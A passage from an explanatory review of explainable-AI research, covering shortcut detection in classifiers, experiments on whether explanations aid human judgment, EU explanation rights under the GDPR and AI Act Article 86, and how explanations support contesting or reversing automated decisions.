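Newer methods try to find suspect features automatically. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. Another language model then lists the concepts that recur, and a person checks the list. In tests where the researchers controlled which spurious features the data contained, this reliably uncovered faults such as a classifier that recognized applause by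 the presence of laughter. The person still has to judge that laughter is the wrong reason, but doesn't have to suspect it beforehand. SpRAy, which found the horse watermark, also pools many explanations.

*UNMASK* (2026) does the same for text, with a check against ordinary labels. For each suspect feature, it takes the training examples that contain the feature but belong to a different class from the one the feature suggests. If the classifier gives these examples the suggested label significantly more often than it does when the feature is absent, the feature goes on to the next stage. In the invented film reviews, 100 negative reviews contain "Blu-ray" and 400 do not. The "Blu-ray" classifier labels all of the 100 positive and none of the 400, so "Blu-ray" would easily pass this check.

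This first stage is close to subgroup testing, and neither can distinguish between words that appear in exactly the same reviews. "Wonderful" appears in the same reviews as the other word, so it would pass the screening with identical figures. *UNMASK* therefore follows the screening with counterfactuals, which can separate the two words.

More information does not always help people notice a fault. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It fails every Black man and passes everyone else, and it is 93.7% accurate. They showed its decisions on eight candidates to 83 people. Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing, but 12 of the 28 people who saw little more than each candidate's profile and the decision raised a problem with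 race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw accuracy figures, with or without charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

All the extra information was correct, but the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model, so the experiment is not evidence against LIME or SHAP. It shows that class-level results can hide a fault from people who don't know how to read them. A rule that predicted a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate. The model differs from that rule only in predicting that Black men will fail, and it is less accurate, so more than half of the people it predicted would fail must have passed. The fuller displays included a confusion matrix, which is meant to reveal problems such as this low precision for "fail".

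### A trial that would settle the question

None of these studies directly compares explanations with the other ways a developer could spend the same time. A trial could do so by giving each participant one trained classifier, its precision and recall for each class, its confusion matrix and the items it got wrong. Half of the classifiers would be sound, and the rest would have a fault that the ordinary test data don't reveal. The researchers would plant some of the faults and use others that had arisen by accident. Some faults would involve features, such as blur, that have no specific location in the picture. The researchers would confirm each fault beforehand by editing inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers, and would not tell participants whether their classifier had a fault.

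They would then randomly assign people to five groups. The first would get nothing more. The second would get explanations taken from a different classifier, to measure the effect of merely seeing something impressive. The third would get explanations of single predictions, and the fourth would get explanations pooled by class. The fifth would get no explanations but could test the classifier on outside data and on subgroups it chose. Every group would have the same time.

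The main results would be how often people named the right fault and how often they judged a sound classifier faulty. Each group would need nearly 100 people examining faulty classifiers, and about as many examining sound ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in how often people named the right fault. If each person judged one classifier, the trial would need about 1,000 people, five times as many as Adebayo and colleagues recruited.

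Explanations would be worth using alongside class-level results if the third or fourth group found more faults than the first two without rejecting more of the sound classifiers. If the fifth group did better still, developers with outside data should start with that data, then use explanations to find the cause of any faults.

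## Do explanations help people judge and contest predictions?

A doctor who sees one prediction from a classifier has to decide whether to follow it, and someone turned down by a lender's model may want to challenge the refusal or find out how to reverse it. Unlike a developer, who can study a classifier over thousands of cases, both may have to rely mostly on an explanation of that one prediction.

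### Following a prediction or overruling it

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is right in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it is also right 80 times. If an explanation leads the doctor to overrule ten of the wrong predictions and four of the right ones, the doctor is right 86 times. If it only makes the doctor more willing to follow every prediction, the doctor trusts the classifier more but still makes the same 20 errors, a problem researchers call over-reliance.

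In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments and find mixed results. Some studies found that explanations made people follow an AI system more often whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced over-reliance and improved decisions. People also tend to think they understand a system better than tests show they do.

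Wrong explanations can harm people's judgment. Morrison and colleagues had people classify birds with an AI system's help, and deliberately wrong explanations lowered their accuracy, especially among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues ran a similar experiment on architectural styles and found that people who had seen wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. But both experiments compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, and most real explanations lie somewhere in between. They also measured how well the person and the system did together, so the errors may have come from changes in trust rather than from misunderstanding the system.

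Other researchers have compared real explanation methods, which differ in how faithful they are. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, the study with huskies and wolves, found no clear link between a method's faithfulness scores and how well people predicted the classifier's output. On some datasets, people did worse with higher-scoring methods. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods also differ in how complicated their heatmaps look, and because people can often recognize what is in a photograph without help.

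### An experiment with explanations of known accuracy

Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by building the data, the AI system and the explanations themselves. Each of their 200 participants saw jagged lines of 200 points. In each line, 30 points contained an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). The rest was random movement, with peaks and valleys of about the same size. The simulated AI system classified each line by the added shape alone. A heatmap highlighted where to look, but people still had to work out that a peak there meant one class and a valley the other.

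Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the system's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Baer and colleagues made the explanations less correct by sliding the highlight sideways until it covered only part of the added shape. Each participant saw explanations at only one level of correctness.

| Share of the shape highlighted | People | Average accuracy | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% interval) | Difference in standard deviations | People who named the right pattern |
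|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | | | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) | −0.31 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 | 2 |

At 70%, the highlight still covered about 21 of the 30 points that mattered, yet people did little better than guessing and nobody got more than 75% right. The study could not establish whether the smaller error, at 85%, did any harm. People's accuracy barely fell between 70% and 55%, which Baer and colleagues interpret as a sign of a threshold below which further errors make no difference. But their accuracy was already so close to the 50% expected from guessing that it had little room to fall.

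Even with a perfect explanation, many people could not reliably predict the system's answers. With full overlap, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern the system used, so the other 11 had learned to predict its answers without being able to say how it worked. Some people described only the coloured regions, not the line underneath, and may never have understood what the highlight was for.

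People were poor judges of what they had learned. With full overlap, 59% said they understood how the system worked. With 70% overlap 40% said so, and with 55% overlap 37% did, although hardly any of them could predict its answers. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then only at 0.28 to 0.43. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by how good it seems.

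The 70% figure doesn't apply to LIME or SHAP, because overlap with a known shape is a different measure from R-squared or a deletion test. The lines also meant nothing to the participants, whereas a doctor might reject a highlight that made no medical sense. Baer and colleagues included no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the worse explanations distracted people or just didn't help them.

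The simulated system was also never wrong, so there were no errors to catch. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the system's accuracy and the correctness of its explanations separately. That would cover the case that matters most for reliance, in which a faithful explanation shows that the system used a bad reason. Such an experiment could show whether explanations improve decisions or just change how much people trust the system, if it included a group that saw no explanations and counted separately the right and wrong predictions that people overruled.

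### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, reports that the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to provide.

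The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

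The press release doesn't specify an explanation method, but the words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, which a poorly fitting LIME surrogate would hardly provide.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, in areas such as hiring and credit. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The European Commission publishes the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

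Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). The final text of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, does not change the article's wording (Council of the EU, 2026). *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date also stayed the same.

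However, the package did postpone the sections on classifying and regulating the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers. They will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by Cuatrecasas, another law firm. A company might therefore argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

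### Why influential features rarely prove a decision wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who seek recourse accept the decision and ask what to change, whereas those who contest it believe it was wrong.

A lender's refusal to make a loan is wrong about the outcome if the applicant would have repaid. It is wrong on the evidence if the applicant's true features give a probability of repayment above the lender's threshold. A refusal can be right on the evidence and still wrong about the outcome, because no set of features predicts repayment perfectly.

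People usually look for a mistake by comparing the explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME's explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval, when most people would expect the opposite. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if that expectation is right and the surrogate fits well enough, the conflict shows only that the model's probability is wrong somewhere near the applicant. The probability for the applicant could still be exactly right.

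Counterfactuals have a similar limit. If the model would approve an almost identical applicant, and the two ought to get the same decision, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for anchors. They consider an error on a similar case a weak reason to overturn a decision, because most models make such errors for most people.

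The intuition can also be mistaken. Two applicants may differ only in age, one 17 and the other 18, yet a lender has good reason to treat them differently.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence. One is an error in the applicant's file, such as a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. If the lender corrects the record, runs the model again and gets an approval, its own standards require it to reverse the refusal. Another is evidence that was not among the model's inputs. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program could produce early drafts and the document's version history.

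They also propose telling people how much equally good models disagree about their case. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever decision the evidence supports, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds for an applicant the lender has already refused. If the refusal was right, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved the loan. The disagreement doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, but it shows that the model's answer depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

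### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused

A true explanation can still mislead an applicant who accepts the decision and wants a different one next time. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives an example based on the rules for US public housing. A family has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from public housing. A language model that had the rules and the application said the assets were the reason for the refusal, which was true, and cited the correct regulation. But if the family brought its assets below the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

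Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing some of the facts it cites, but not what the person is asking for, would reverse the decision. Such an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal (each set is called an abductive explanation). The family's refusal has two such sets, which share no facts, so an explanation that gives only one of them is not recourse-valid.

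Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems, into programs. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, citing only one was almost never enough. The public housing program refused 2,292 of the possible combinations of facts, and 2,204 of those refusals had more than one reason. These figures count every combination once, however rare in practice, so the share could be much lower among real applicants.

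Twenty language models then explained a sample of refusals. For the smaller models, checking whether an explanation cited a true reason identified recourse-valid explanations well when only one reason applied (AUC 0.93), but no better than chance when several applied (AUC 0.49).

Stronger models gave recourse-valid explanations more often. For refusals with several reasons, five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Prompting the weaker models to name every rule behind the refusal raised their scores by 14 to 61 percentage points, but asking three of them what the person should change did not help.

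The recourse-valid standard is also lenient, because it counts any possible change to the cited facts, including changes that aren't in the explanation. When Arunkumar applied the specific changes that those three models proposed, the request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. For many refusals under the benefit rules, nothing the applicant could change would have helped, and a useful explanation would have to include that fact.

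These programs follow written rules, so Arunkumar could compute every reason exactly. Computing them exactly is often impractical for a large trained classifier, but the same problem arises. Shanklin and colleagues discuss an example, credit notices based on Shapley values.

### What error rates tell the person affected

Class-level results can give someone a reason to doubt a decision even when the explanation looks convincing. Suppose a university runs a cheating detector on 1,000 exams, and 50 of the students cheated:

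| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Did not cheat | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The detector is 95.7% accurate and catches 90% of the cheats. But its precision for "accused" is only 54%, so nearly half of the accused students are innocent. An explanation might show a student that the program reacted to unusually regular sentences, but it would not show how often such accusations are wrong.

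Results for subgroups can be more informative. Suppose 200 of the students write in a second language, and 30 of the 38 falsely accused students are in this group. If these 200 students cheat and are caught at the same rates as the others, the detector accuses 39 of them, 9 of whom cheated. Precision is then 23% for this group and 82% for the other students.

These figures affect how much weight an accusation deserves, though they don't prove that any particular student is innocent. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that organizations should be especially willing to consider new evidence when a model predicts poorly or its prediction for the case is uncertain. Article 86 doesn't mention error rates, so it may not give people a way to get them.

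The figures are also harder to produce for loans, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can't calculate precision for refusals unless it lends to some applicants the model would reject.

### The case for explanations as a starting point

Supporters of explanations argue that people need them to challenge decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) summarizes two influential versions of this view. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactuals help people contest decisions by showing which factors mattered. Vredenburgh based the right to an explanation on people's need to speak up for themselves in an informed way, which centrally involves being able to contest decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that consumers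 cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without insight into why the algorithm reached it.

The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues do not refute this defence, because they concern what an explanation can establish without other evidence. People often begin an appeal without proof. For example, a customer who learns that a credit agency relied on an unpaid bill can reply that the bill was someone else's. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can start a challenge. They also want people to see the data used about them and to test the model on other values, which overlaps with what the Court suggested. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a company has done enough by sending an explanation.

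Defenders of explanations have a stronger case on discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out of their analysis. If changing only an applicant's sex would turn a refusal into an approval, a single accurate counterfactual showing this is good grounds for a complaint, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. The absence of such a counterfactual doesn't show that the model is free of discrimination, because other features can act as proxies for sex.

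Companies may object that training many models, answering queries and reading extra evidence cost money and could reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an organization that cannot support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision.

An experiment on appeals could show how much each kind of information helps. Researchers would collect past decisions that independent reviewers had already judged right or wrong, and place known errors in some of the files. They would randomly assign people to receive the bare decision, a list of influential features, or their own data with a chance to test other values. Half of each group would also get the class-level error rates. A separate panel would rule on the appeals without knowing what information each person had received. The best information would lead the panel to overturn the most wrong decisions without overturning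 more of the right ones.

Advice on how to reverse a decision is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the suggested change to the input and rerun the model, as Arunkumar did. But researchers would have to follow real applicants to learn how many could make the change and whether the lender was still using the same model when they reapplied.
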